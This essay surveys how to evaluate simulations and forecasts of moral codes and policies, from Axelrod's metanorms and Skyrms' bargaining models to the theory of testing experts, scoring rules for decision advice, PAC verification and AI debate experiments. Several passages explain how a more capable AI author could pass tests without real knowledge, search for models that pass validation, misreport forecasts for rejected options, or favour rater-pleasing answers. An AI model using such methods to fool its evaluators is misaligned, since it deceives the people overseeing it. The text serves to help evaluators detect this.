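Existing simulations of morality usually test only whether a norm would last, not how good its consequences would be. Robert Axelrod published one of the best known in 1986, a game in which 20 agents each get a chance to defect. Defecting earns an agent 3 points and lowers every other agent's score by 1.

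Each time an agent has the chance to defect, the program draws a random probability that any given agent will see the defection. Every agent has levels of boldness and vengefulness, both between 0 and 1. It defects if its boldness is higher than the chance of being seen, and its vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a defector it has seen. A punished defector loses 9 points, and the punisher loses 2. After four rounds, agents with scores well above average have two offspring, those well below have none, and the rest have one, with occasional mutations.

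Axelrod ran the game five times for 100 generations and got three quite different outcomes. He still concluded that the norm against defecting would collapse, because players who punish defectors lose points that other players keep. Galan and Izquierdo confirmed this with 1,000 runs of up to a million generations, in which the norm almost always collapsed.

Axelrod then added a metanorm, under which agents also punish anyone they catch failing to punish a defector. This punishment again lowers the offender's payoff by 9 and the punisher's by 2. The norm held in all five of his runs, and he concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the starting conditions are favourable enough. Galan and Izquierdo also found that the norm nearly always held after 100 generations, but it usually collapsed in longer runs.

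The payoffs help explain why. Suppose everybody always punishes, and the chance of being seen is $s$. A defector gains 3 while each of the others loses 1, which puts the defector 4 points ahead of them. The defector can expect to lose $19 \times 9s = 171s$ in punishments, and each of the others can expect to lose $2s$ by punishing. Agents reproduce according to their scores relative to one another, so defecting pays if

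$$4 > 171s - 2s, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad s < \frac{4}{169} \approx 2.4\%.$$

Agents therefore come to defect only when others are very unlikely to see them. But then an agent who sees a defection and ignores it is also unlikely to be caught. Ignoring defections becomes the better strategy, so vengefulness falls and boldness rises. When nobody defects, vengefulness has no effect on scores and can drift downwards by chance, so few punishers may be left when the next bold agent appears.

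Galan and Izquierdo also changed some of Axelrod's other assumptions.

| Change to the metanorms game | What happened to the norm |
|---|---|
| Mutations are ten times rarer | It collapsed much sooner and recovered less often |
| Punishing people who fail to punish costs both sides a tenth as much | It collapsed quickly |
| Random pairs of agents compete to reproduce | It collapsed quickly |
| Defecting earns 10 points instead of 3 | It held in almost all runs |

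The last result follows from the same calculation, though it looks absurd. A larger temptation raises the threshold from 4/169 to 11/169, or about 6.5%. Agents defect more openly, so other agents are more likely to catch those who fail to punish, and vengefulness stays high. The result also depends on the model using one number for how keen an agent is to punish defectors and how keen it is to punish those who let defectors off. Real people complain far more readily about a colleague who arrives late than about colleagues who don't object to the lateness.

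Axelrod's payoffs are also extreme in size. In one round, an agent can gain 3 points by defecting and lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. Galan and Izquierdo consider smaller costs more realistic, and the norm collapses when they are used. They do not blame Axelrod, since nobody in 1986 had the computing power for such tests.

The right run length depends on what a generation represents, which the model doesn't specify. If a generation is 25 years, Axelrod's 100 generations cover 2,500 years, and a later collapse has little practical importance. If it is a month in which people copy successful neighbours, 100 generations is about eight years, and the longer runs matter a great deal. Mutation is another assumption with no obvious counterpart in a real society. *Axelrod's metanorms models* explains that without mutation, a population of identical agents would never change, so a society's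 starting point could determine its future permanently. With even rare mutations, the starting point has no influence in the long run.

The metanorms game is therefore no basis for predicting whether a real norm would last. Axelrod's simpler result, that the ability to punish offenders may not be enough to maintain a norm, has held up under much more testing. It is useful to anyone designing a code that relies on ordinary people to enforce it.

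### Dividing a cake

In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), the philosopher Brian Skyrms used similar methods to ask why people tend to divide things equally. Two agents each demand a share of a cake. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Strategies that do well become more common.

Suppose modest agents demand a third, fair agents a half and greedy agents two-thirds. A population of fair agents is stable because everyone gets a half, while a modest newcomer would get a third and a greedy one nothing. But an equal mix of modest and greedy agents is also stable. Modest agents always get a third, and greedy agents average a third because they get two-thirds in half of their meetings and nothing in the rest. A fair newcomer would average only a quarter, getting a half with modest partners and nothing with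 greedy ones.

With a cake of ten slices and random meetings, fair division took over from about 62% of random starting points. Skyrms then supposed that agents meet their own kind more often than chance. Let $r$ be the probability that an agent automatically meets its own kind, and let $m$ be the share of modest agents. Greedy agents meet modest ones with probability $(1-r)m$, and they do as well as the modest when this is a half. A rare fair agent then gets

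$$\frac{r}{2} + \frac{(1-r)m}{2} = \frac{r}{2} + \frac{1}{4},$$

which is more than a third if $r$ is above one-sixth. So even a fairly weak tendency to meet one's own kind lets fair agents break up the mix. Skyrms suggested that this might be the beginning of an explanation of our concept of justice.

Justin D'Arms, Robert Batterman and Krzysztof Górny objected in 1998 to his assumption about who meets whom. If fair agents can find one another, greedy agents have just as much reason to avoid one another and look for modest partners. In the extreme case, a greedy agent always pairs with a modest one if any is available. Greedy agents then do as well as modest ones when they outnumber them two to one, because half the greedy agents find a modest partner. A rare fair agent who meets another fair agent with probability $r$, and otherwise meets people at random, gets $r/2 + (1-r)/6$ on average,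 which is more than a third only if $r$ is above one-half. Fair agents now need to find one another three times as reliably.

Whether fairness spreads depends on how people choose their partners. Researchers can learn how people choose by observing real markets or villages, but not by running the model more often.

### Norms that last and norms that are good

Correctly predicting that a norm will last does not prove that the norm is good. The equal mix of modest and greedy agents, for example, lasts even though it wastes a third of all the cake.

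When two greedy agents meet, both get nothing, and when two modest agents meet, they each take a third of the cake and leave a third. Agents in the mix therefore get a third of a cake on average, when they could all have had half.

Punishment can also maintain almost any rule. If "defecting" in Axelrod's game stood for teaching girls to read, the program would run the same way, and a stable norm against it would be a disaster. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson made this point in the title of their 1992 article, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. But an admirable code might disappear because more aggressive neighbours conquer its followers.

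### The moral view in the outcome measure

An author who ranks moral codes by how good they are has to score their outcomes, and the choice of score already depends on a moral view. Suppose a simulation predicts the well-being of three equally large groups under two policies.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Total | Worst-off group | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 10 | 1 | 21 | 1 | 7.32 |
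| Policy B | 7 | 6 | 5 | 18 | 5 | 7.33 |

Policy A has the higher total, but policy B is much better for the worst-off group. Adding up the square roots of what each group has is a compromise, because it gives more weight to gains for people who have little. Going from 1 to 2 adds 0.41 to the score, while going from 9 to 10 adds only 0.16. B scores higher by this measure, but by less than 0.01. If the two better-off groups would have 10.03 under A instead of 10, A would score higher, and no social simulation is accurate enough to detect that 0.3% difference.

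Hooker's definition gives "some priority" to the worst-off without specifying how much, but a program needs a number. A programmer can set the priority by raising each group's well-being to a power $p$ before adding. Setting $p = 1$ gives the total, and $p = 0.5$ gives the sum of square roots. Policy A overtakes B at about $p = 0.505$, so two authors with identical and perfectly accurate simulations could recommend different policies because one chose 0.50 and the other 0.51.

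Choosing the wrong policy would hardly matter by the square-root measure, on which the two are almost equal, but it would matter to someone who cares about the total, and even more to the third group. An evaluator should therefore ask for separate results for each group, so that she can apply her own weights. She should also ask what the author counted as well-being, and whether the groups include everyone the code affects.

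### Codes that change what people value

A moral code changes the people who later judge it. Suppose a society adopts a new code that emphasizes obedience. People today rate their way of life at 7 out of 10 and life under the new code at 4. Their grandchildren, who grow up with the code, rate life under it at 8 and the old way of life at 3. A simulation could predict all four ratings correctly, but the ratings alone wouldn't show which way of life is better, because each generation prefers its own.

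People's later approval of a moral change can be some evidence that the change was good. People who grow up after the abolition of slavery see its wrongness more clearly than many who grew up with it, and we have good reason to trust their judgement over that of their ancestors. But people can learn to be content with very little because they have never known anything else. John Stuart Mill proposed in *Utilitarianism* that the best judges of two pleasures are people who have experienced both. This test is hard to apply to moral codes, because few people have lived under two of them and simulated people have not lived under any.

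### Experiments in living

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society should permit different "experiments of living" so that people could find out in practice which ways of life are worth adopting. Elizabeth Anderson's 1991 article *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* argues that Mill's early life was such an experiment.

Mill's father raised him on the philosophy of Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasure was the only good and that pleasures differed only in quantity. At 20, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for came about, and realised that he wouldn't. He fell into a depression, and reading Wordsworth's poetry helped him recover. According to Anderson, Bentham's theory could explain neither the depression nor the recovery. Mill came to believe that some pleasures are of a higher kind than others, and that people need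 to cultivate their feelings as well as their reasoning.

One person's life is weak evidence, and Mill might have become depressed under any philosophy. But his experience gave him a reason to doubt Bentham's measure, as well as a low score on it. A simulation that scored lives by that measure could have rated Mill's upbringing a success or a failure, but it couldn't have shown that the measure left out something important.

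In many Israeli kibbutzim, communal settlements whose members shared property and income, children slept in a separate children's house. The founders hoped this would free women from domestic work and raise cooperative adults. Over the decades, more and more parents wanted their children at home at night, and by the end of the 1990s practically all kibbutzim had given up the practice. A simulation designed by the founders might well have tracked equality and cooperation but left out how parents felt about sleeping apart from their children.

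Such experiments have serious weaknesses as evidence for a code meant for everybody. Kibbutz members chose to join, or grew up with parents who had, and those who disliked the life could leave. Volunteers may find a demanding code easier than most people would, so success among them doesn't show that 90% of the world could internalize it. Failure is also hard to interpret. If the most skilled members of a commune leave for better pay, equal incomes may fail there but survive in a whole country, where leaving is harder. Researchers can use a simulation to explore what happens as more people adopt a code or as leaving becomes harder, provided they have evidence about how people would respond.

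## Mathematical limits on testing an author who knows more

An evaluator who can't judge an author's assumptions can still set a test and see whether the simulation passes. Mathematicians and economists have worked out what a pass proves when the author knows more than the evaluator. Some of their results are discouraging, but each holds only under conditions that an evaluator can sometimes avoid.

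### Searching for a model that passes

Suppose a validation test passes only 1% of wrong models. An author who submits a single wrong model will almost certainly fail. But if the author first tries 500 wrong models with independent results, each has a 99% chance of failing, and the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993.$$

The author then submits a model that passed. The evaluator, who never hears about the other models, believes that a wrong model had only a 1% chance of passing.

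This can happen without anyone cheating. If 500 teams each build one wrong model, about five will pass, and a council that invites only teams with validated models will hear from those five.

The calculation assumes that authors can find out whether a model passes before they submit it. They usually can if the test uses past data, but not if it uses outcomes that don't exist yet. If the evaluator accepts one model and then waits for new data, searching doesn't help the author, and the chance of passing is 1% again. The calculation also assumes that the models pass or fail independently. Five hundred small variations on one model tend to pass or fail together, so they give the author far fewer than 500 independent chances.

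An evaluator who has to use past data can make the test harder to pass by chance by including more outcomes. If the test has $n$ yes-or-no outcomes and a wrong model has an even chance of getting each one right, it gets them all right with probability $1/2^n$. The chance that any of $N$ wrong models does so is therefore at most $N/2^n$. To keep this below 1%, the evaluator needs 16 outcomes if the author tries 500 models, and 47 if the author tries a trillion. A search two billion times as large requires a test only about three times as long, which helps an evaluator facing a fast AI author. But the evaluator needs an upper limit on the number of models tried, and few kinds of policy have produced 47 independent outcomes. Even a good model would get some outcomes wrong, so a realistic test would have to allow mistakes and be longer still.

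### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster who knows nothing about the subject and can't see the answers in advance can still pass some tests, including calibration. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in the 1990s that a forecaster can guarantee good calibration whatever the outcomes are. According to *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022), they had trouble publishing the result because journals replied that it "cannot be true".

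Calibration is sometimes easy to achieve. If wet and dry days alternate, a forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated, although somebody who had noticed the pattern could predict every day correctly. It is harder when the weather depends on the forecast. Suppose it rains whenever she announces a chance below 50% and stays dry otherwise. Then no deterministic forecasting method can be calibrated, because every forecast below 50% is too low and every other forecast is too high.

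The forecaster can avoid this problem by randomizing. Suppose she tosses a coin each day to decide between forecasting a 45% and a 55% chance of rain, and the weather can't depend on how the coin lands. In the long run, it must rain on about the same share of 45% days as 55% days. If it rains on half of all days, both forecasts are within five points of the actual frequency. If it starts to rain more often, she can switch to a higher pair of forecasts.

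Hart proves the general result by imagining a game between the forecaster and a "rainmaker", who chooses the weather to make her look bad. Hart first assumes that she knows the rainmaker's strategy, including the probabilities of any random choices. She can work out each day's chance of rain and announce it, rounded to the nearest 10%. On days when she says 70%, the true chance is between 65% and 75%. Over enough such days, the share with rain will be within five points of the average true chance, and so within ten points of her forecast.

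She therefore has a good reply to every strategy the rainmaker could use, provided she knows which one it is. To show that one reply works against them all, we need John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. It applies here because the game has a finite number of moves and both players can randomize. In such games, whatever a player can secure on average when she knows her opponent's strategy, she can also secure without knowing it. So there is a single random strategy that keeps her calibrated against every rainmaker.

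Hart shows that $N^3$ days of forecasts are enough to bring the expected calibration error down to $1/N$. A forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can therefore reduce that error to ten percentage points in 1,000 days and to one point in a million days. No government will ever make the million policy forecasts that such a forecaster would need to get within one point, but it also won't make enough to prove that an honest forecaster is that well calibrated.

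Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, recommend a stricter measure, the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. When wet and dry days alternate, a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, and one who knows the pattern scores 0, the best possible score. But if a fair coin decided the weather, nobody could reliably do better than 0.25. An evaluator who sees 0.25 therefore can't tell whether the forecaster is ignorant or the world is unpredictable. Foster and Vohra (2011) point out in *Calibration* that scores of this kind are good for comparing two forecasters but can't establish whether a single one knows the truth.

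### Why a cleverer test doesn't help

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that no test that meets three conditions can separate an expert from an ignorant forecaster. The test must give its verdict after a fixed number of periods, the forecaster must know what the test is, and anyone who announces the true probabilities must pass with a high probability, say 90%, whatever those probabilities are. An ignorant forecaster can then also pass with a probability of at least 90%, whatever happens.

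Suppose an author has to give a probability for each of ten ranges in which next year's unemployment rate could fall, and fails if the rate falls in the range they rated least likely. The smallest of ten probabilities that add up to 100% can't be more than 10%, so an author who knows and reports the true probabilities passes at least 90% of the time. An author who knows nothing can pick one range at random, give it 1%, and give the other nine 11% each. Wherever unemployment ends up, there is a one in ten chance that the author picked that range, so this author also passes 90% of the time.

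The general proof resembles Hart's. It treats the test as a game in which Nature chooses the process that produces the outcomes and tries to make the forecaster fail. If the forecaster knew the process, she could pass by announcing its probabilities, because the test has to pass anyone who announces the true ones. Nature can't gain by choosing the process at random, since a lottery over processes is itself a process whose probabilities the forecaster could announce. She therefore has a good reply to each of Nature's choices, and a version of the minimax theorem gives her one random strategy that works against all of them.

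Keeping the test secret doesn't solve the problem. Foster and Vohra note that the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known tests. If each of those tests passes a forecaster who reports the true probabilities, so does the random mixture.

The theorem applies to forecasters who are trying to pass the test. If a team carelessly holds rents fixed in its model, a sensible test may well catch the mistake, because the team isn't randomizing its forecasts to satisfy the evaluator. How much a pass should increase the evaluator's trust therefore depends on whether the author could have designed the forecasts around the test. That is unlikely for most academic modellers, but an evaluator can't rule it out for an AI system that is much better at mathematics than she is.

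A simulation gives an evaluator a complete theory rather than just a list of forecasts, because she can run it for histories that never happened as well as for the one that did. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) describes a test that uses such a theory and that an ignorant author can't be sure of passing. Tests of this kind can fail an author after a finite number of periods but can never finally pass one, and an ignorant author may take extremely long to fail. Shmaya proved in 2008 that an ignorant forecaster can pass practically any test that uses only forecasts for the history that happened, even if the test runs forever.

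### Setting forecasters against each other

Testing works differently with a second forecaster, because the two forecasts can contradict each other. Suppose one forecaster repeatedly gives a 40% chance that unemployment will rise next month, and another repeatedly gives 30% for the same months. The long-run frequency for those months can't be both, so at least one forecaster must be wrong.

*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes a cross-calibration test, which requires each forecaster to be calibrated separately for every combination of forecasts that keeps recurring. Someone who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long run, whatever the others predict. If such a person takes part, an ignorant forecaster fails for all but a topologically "small" set of the processes that could be generating the outcomes. A set that is small in this sense is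 not necessarily improbable.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, show that an evaluator can identify which of two forecasters is informed, to any desired degree of certainty, within a fixed time and without prior knowledge of the process. Their test amounts to asking whose forecasts made the actual events more likely. Suppose the two disagree about 100 months, as above, and unemployment rises in 40 of them. The forecasts of 40% made this record

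$$\left(\frac{0.4}{0.3}\right)^{40}\left(\frac{0.6}{0.7}\right)^{60} \approx 9.6$$

times as likely as the forecasts of 30% did. That is reasonable evidence but not overwhelming, and it took more than eight years to collect. If one forecaster had said 80% and the other 20%, ten months with eight rises would have given a ratio of $4^6$, or about 4,000. So it pays to ask rival authors about the questions on which they disagree most.

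Comparing a forecaster with a better-informed rival can reveal ignorance that testing her alone would miss. Suppose the chance of rain each day is either 90% or 10%, and a hidden coin toss decides which. A forecaster who can't see the coin can do no better than to say 50% every day, and she passes when tested alone because it rains on about half the days. But if a rival can see the coin, it rains on about 90% of the days when he says 90% and only about 10% of the others, which shows that he has information she lacks.

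These results assume that one of the forecasters is informed. Foster and Vohra describe a result of Olszewski and Sandroni for the case where none is. If a test always selects a forecaster who knows the truth when there is one, several ignorant forecasters can each pass it with false forecasts, without coordinating. Feinberg and Stewart offer a stricter version of their test that ignorant forecasters almost never pass together, but it also fails some forecasters who know the truth.

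A council could get rival simulations from two AI developers, and it would learn most if the two had different training data and no reason to cooperate. Two copies of the same system would probably agree, leaving the council no disagreement to test. A simulation that clearly beat its rival could still be wrong about vouchers, just as a bus model with a perfect record could be wrong about a fare cut.

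### Restricting what the author may claim

Sandroni's theorem also assumes that any process might be the true one. An evaluator who knows something about the process can design a better test. Suppose she knows that vouchers have the same chance of success in every county, independently of the others, and that this chance is a multiple of 10%. The author has to name the chance in advance. After several hundred counties, only the correct number will fit the results, so an author who guesses among the eleven possibilities passes about one time in eleven, while one who knows the answer nearly always passes.

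The minimax argument fails in this case because the evaluator doesn't allow a lottery over the eleven chances as a theory. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) considers a slightly looser restriction, which allows any theory in which the order of the outcomes carries no information. These theories include lotteries over fixed chances, so with a limited amount of data an ignorant author can again pass any test that an informed one is likely to pass.

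Researchers have looked for restrictions that are easier to justify. Foster and Vohra describe a test by Al-Najjar, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Weinstein for processes in which forecasters can learn from data and eventually need no more of it. The forecaster must name a date by which she will have learned enough to make sharp predictions about later frequencies, and an uninformed forecaster can't pass. Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, instead gives the evaluator prior beliefs about which processes are likely. Under those beliefs, the evaluator's test separates informed from uninformed experts with high probability. It rejects informed experts in cases where the evaluator would soon have learned the true probabilities without them, which is perhaps not a serious flaw.

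All of these tests require the evaluator to know something reliable about the process, but the author may know far more about it than she does. For example, vouchers don't work equally often everywhere, because counties differ in rents and vacancies. If she bases a test on the assumption that they do, it will fail an author who correctly predicts the differences.

### Limits on computing power

By the minimax theorem, a winning strategy exists, but finding it may take more computation than anyone can do. Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, use this difficulty to build a test. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes longer than multiplying 97 by 89 to get it. For numbers with many hundreds of digits, nobody knows how to find the factors in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

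In their test, the evaluator reads the sequence of outcomes as a code for a large number followed by a list of possible prime factors. She fails the forecaster only if the list is correct and the forecaster, having seen the number, gave that list a very low probability. A forecaster who announces the true probabilities will rarely fail, because very improbable events rarely happen. But to be sure of passing, an ignorant forecaster must give the right factors a reasonable probability for any number, so the forecasts could be used to factor it. To be sure of passing a second test in the paper, an ignorant forecaster would have to solve even harder problems. The evaluator can check the forecasts very quickly in both tests.

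Fortnow and Vohra's result shows that ignorant forecasters can't pass every test with little computation, but it doesn't show that they would struggle with the tests a council is likely to set. Their argument relies on a world whose outcomes reveal the factors of large numbers, which unemployment figures don't do. Forecasters can pass the calibration test, which people do use, with quite simple procedures. Fortnow and Vohra's conclusion that Sandroni's theorem has little relevance to practical forecasting is therefore too reassuring.

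It also protects the evaluator less as the author's computing power grows. Foster and Vohra conclude that people should be sceptical of a forecast when the forecaster is vastly more complicated than the simple test it passed. A language model with hundreds of billions of parameters that passes a calibration check done on a spreadsheet is a good example.

Evaluators can also pay authors by results instead of testing them. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) finds that such contracts can have terms that real experts would accept and charlatans would refuse, provided the real experts can keep acquiring information. But payment by results creates a new difficulty when the forecast helps determine the outcome.

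### Forecasts that decide the policy

A council can either give out housing vouchers or subsidize builders. An author estimates each policy's chance of meeting the council's target, and the council adopts the one with the higher chance. Two years later, it pays the author based on the forecast's accuracy. Nobody finds out how the rejected policy would have done, so the author can misreport that policy's chance without being punished.

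To see how this could distort the advice, suppose the author's payment is 1 minus the squared error. If the author announces probability $p$ for a policy whose true chance of success is $q$, the expected payment is

$$1 - q(1-q) - (p-q)^2.$$

The last term is zero if the author is honest, so honesty maximises the expected payment for a single forecast. But the term $q(1-q)$ is larger for uncertain outcomes than for nearly certain ones. Suppose vouchers have a 60% chance of meeting the target and the builders' subsidy has only a 10% chance. If the author reports both correctly, the council chooses vouchers and the author's expected payment is 0.76. If the author instead claims that vouchers have a 5% chance, but still reports 10% for the subsidy, the council chooses the subsidy and the expected payment rises to 0.91. The author therefore earns more by steering the council towards a policy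 that will almost certainly fail, and the false forecast is never checked because the council doesn't try vouchers.

A real council would notice that both forecasts were dismal and might reject both policies, but the same incentive can arise with less suspicious numbers. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) work out a remedy in which the council has to give every option some chance of being chosen, then divide the payment for the chosen option by that option's probability of being chosen.

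Suppose the council adopts the policy with the better forecast with a probability of 95%, and the other with a probability of 5%. It then multiplies the payment by about 1.05 in the likely case and by 20 in the unlikely one. Write $S_V$ and $S_B$ for the author's expected payments for the voucher and builder forecasts before this adjustment. If vouchers have the better forecast, the author can expect

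$$0.95 \times \frac{S_V}{0.95} + 0.05 \times \frac{S_B}{0.05} = S_V + S_B.$$

Because the probabilities cancel, the author gets the same expected payment whichever policy the council favours, and can increase it only by making both forecasts accurate.

| | Honest forecasts (60% and 10%) | False forecast for vouchers (5% and 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Council always picks the better forecast | 0.76 | 0.91 |
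| Council picks it 95% of the time, no division | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Council picks it 95% of the time and divides | 1.67 | 1.37 |

The middle row shows that an occasional random choice isn't enough by itself. When a lie has only a 5% chance of being caught, catching it also has to count twenty times as much. Chen and colleagues compare the council to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam paper. Students will prepare equally for every question only if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be marked.

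Chen and colleagues also prove that some randomness is unavoidable, apart from rare exceptions when there is a single expert. If two experts disagree only about an option the council will certainly not choose, any given report would earn both the same expected payment. No payment rule can then make each expert's honest report that expert's single best choice. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for decision makers who always take the action that looks best.

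### Why governments rarely choose at random

A council that follows this scheme must sometimes adopt a policy that it expects to be worse. In the example, a 5% chance of adopting the subsidy lowers the overall chance of success from 60% to 57.5%. The average loss is small, but if the draw picks the subsidy, councillors have to tell voters that they chose it by lottery against the best available advice. They would be tempted to draw again, and an author who expects them to do so has no reason to be honest about the rejected option. Some policies, such as letting an epidemic run unchecked, are so harmful that no government would accept even a small chance of having to adopt them.

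Making the random choice rarer lessens this problem but makes the payments more extreme. The council has to multiply the payment by 100 if the chance is 1%, and by 1,000 if it is 0.1%. Chen, Kash and colleagues show in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that the most the organiser might have to pay grows without limit as the smallest probability approaches zero. The mathematics also assumes that authors care only about their average payment, but a small firm might well prefer a safe lie to an honest forecast with highly uncertain pay.

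Most importantly, the authors must not care which policy is chosen. A small bonus for accuracy won't sway a building company that would earn millions from the subsidy. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) describes payments that compensate experts when the decision goes against their interests. But in that model the decision doesn't affect the outcome the expert predicts, and the evaluator would have to know the size of the expert's stake. If the author were an AI whose goals nobody fully understands, the evaluator couldn't be sure what to compensate.

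The council can avoid the lottery by asking a single expert to recommend a policy and linking the payment to how well that policy turns out. Chen and colleagues show that the expert can then have good reason to name the best option, but the council gets no trustworthy forecasts for the alternatives. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests asking for forecasts of a proxy, something the council will observe whatever it decides, and using them to choose a policy. This works only to the extent that the proxy predicts the outcome that matters.

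### Checking a learner's work with less data

An evaluator may also be able to use her own data to check an author's claims. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021), Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff asked how much data this takes. According to *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024), their paper began the study of PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification.

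A prover, who may have vast data and computing power, claims to have found a rule that predicts nearly as well as the best rule of some agreed kind. The rule might predict which households will move within a year. A verifier with a small random sample from the same population questions the prover, then accepts or rejects the claim. The verifier should almost always end up with a good rule if the prover is honest, and should almost never accept a bad one, however cleverly the prover lies.

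The verifier can easily check how often a given rule is wrong by trying it on a few hundred random households, however complicated the rule is. The claim that no other rule would do much better is harder to check. A dishonest author might hand over a mediocre rule and say that households are too unpredictable for a more accurate one.

Suppose a county has 10,000 equally common types of household. The author claims that whether a household moves is like a coin toss, so no rule can be right more than half the time. In fact, households of the same type always do the same thing. To learn a rule that is right 95% of the time, the verifier would need to see about nine types in ten, which takes roughly 23,000 households. But she can catch the lie with a random sample of 1,000 by comparing households of the same type. The sample will contain about 50 matching pairs. If the author were telling the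 truth, the two households would behave alike in about 25 of them. She finds that they behave alike in all 50 and rejects the claim without having learned the rule.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that checking requires far less data than learning for some kinds of rule, but they found another kind for which it takes almost as much. They also gave a protocol with several rounds of questions in which the prover can look up the answer for any case it chooses, while the verifier needs only random cases.

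Checking an author's claim also saves little data when there is little to learn, as with a policy's average treatment effect, which is a single number. In the school payment example, a trial with 250 children in each group had a margin of error of about 7.6 percentage points, and the margin stays the same if an author claims that the effect is exactly 8 points. An evaluator who wants to check that claim to within two points needs about as large a trial as she would need to measure the effect without the author's help. Checking complicated claims, such as how the effect varies among thousands of kinds of household, is more likely to save data.

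This guarantee covers every strategy a dishonest author could use, so unlike the computational way around Sandroni's theorem, it doesn't weaken as the author becomes more capable. But the verifier needs random samples from the population that the claim is about. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) shows this requirement both when she assumes nothing about the population and when she already knows how common each type of case is. If the author supplies her sample, or can influence which households are in it, the guarantee no longer holds.

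A county that has never had vouchers can only provide samples of life without them. The verifier could use these samples to confirm that the author's rule correctly predicts who moves now, but the rule might still fail when landlords respond to the vouchers. A pilot would provide samples from people with vouchers, and an author's help might let her check a detailed account of the policy's effects with fewer participants than she would need alone. The guarantee would then cover households like those in the pilot, but not the effect on rents if every household got a voucher.

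## Experiments with judges weaker than the author

A council with no data on life under vouchers can't test the forecast against a sample, so it has to decide how much to trust the author. Patients face a similar problem when two surgeons disagree. In his 2001 article *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably choose between experts without becoming one. Researchers have since tested a version of this question by having capable AI systems argue before less capable judges.

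### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Goldman listed five things a novice can consider: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and track records.

A novice often can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but she can notice when one of two experts answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman counted this as indirect evidence of expertise, but warned that a well-coached speaker can give the same impression. The evidence is even weaker with a language model, which can produce a fluent answer to any objection within seconds.

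The agreement of other experts counts as evidence only if they would have disagreed had the claim been false. Suppose an expert endorses 80% of true forecasts and 20% of false ones, and the council starts with even odds. One endorsement raises the odds that the forecast is true to 4 to 1, and a second, independent one raises them to 16 to 1. If the second expert is a copy that always endorses what the first endorses, the odds stay at 4 to 1, however many copies agree. Goldman made the same point about a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Copies of a language model vary a little because the program picks words partly at random, so their agreement can rule out a chance error but not one they all learned in training.

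An AI system's credentials are mostly scores on standard tests, few of which involve predicting what a policy will do. Its developer's interests are easy enough to see, since a company that sells forecasts wants customers to believe them. It is much harder to find out whether training has made the system favour some answers, such as those that please the people rating it. Copies of the system would share any such tendency, so asking several would not cancel it out.

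Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. But an AI author is likely to lack a track record for a new policy, and the theorems on testing experts show that a forecaster can earn some good records without knowing anything about the subject.

### Neither an instrument nor an expert

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that an AI author differs from the many other things we trust without following how they work, at least if it is based on deep learning, the technique behind language models.

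Scientists trust a Geiger counter because radiation physically causes its reading. They don't need to know how the cause works, just as alchemists tested acids with litmus centuries before anyone had heard of pH. An ordinary computer simulation has no such link to its target, but people wrote its procedure from principles they can state and examine, and in theory somebody could work through it by hand. A deep learning model has neither a physical link to its target nor a procedure written from stated principles. Anyone with access can read its parameters, but nobody can say what general rules they amount to or when those rules will fail.

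We can't directly inspect a human expert's reasoning either, but we rely on experts because we presume that they have good reasons for their claims and report those reasons honestly. Duede denies that trust in a deep learning model can rest on this presumption. Language models now generate reasons for their answers, which weakens the contrast with human experts somewhat, but those reasons may have little to do with how the model produced the answer.

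Duede also doesn't think that past accuracy is enough. Two models can do equally well on test data and behave very differently in use, and the tests may not include rare events. This view is stricter than computational reliabilism. Still, Duede doesn't conclude that scientists are wrong to rely on deep learning, only that the justification must take a new form.

The argument gives the council a reason to care what the AI author provides. People can examine the procedure in an ordinary simulation, whoever or whatever wrote it. If the AI provides only a forecast, or a simulation whose agents are language models, the council has to rely on a process that nobody can examine in that way.

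### Two debaters and a judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie, so the judge could pick the right answer even if she couldn't find it herself.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, and each debater defended one of them for three rounds. Debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

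| Share of correct answers | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language-model judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

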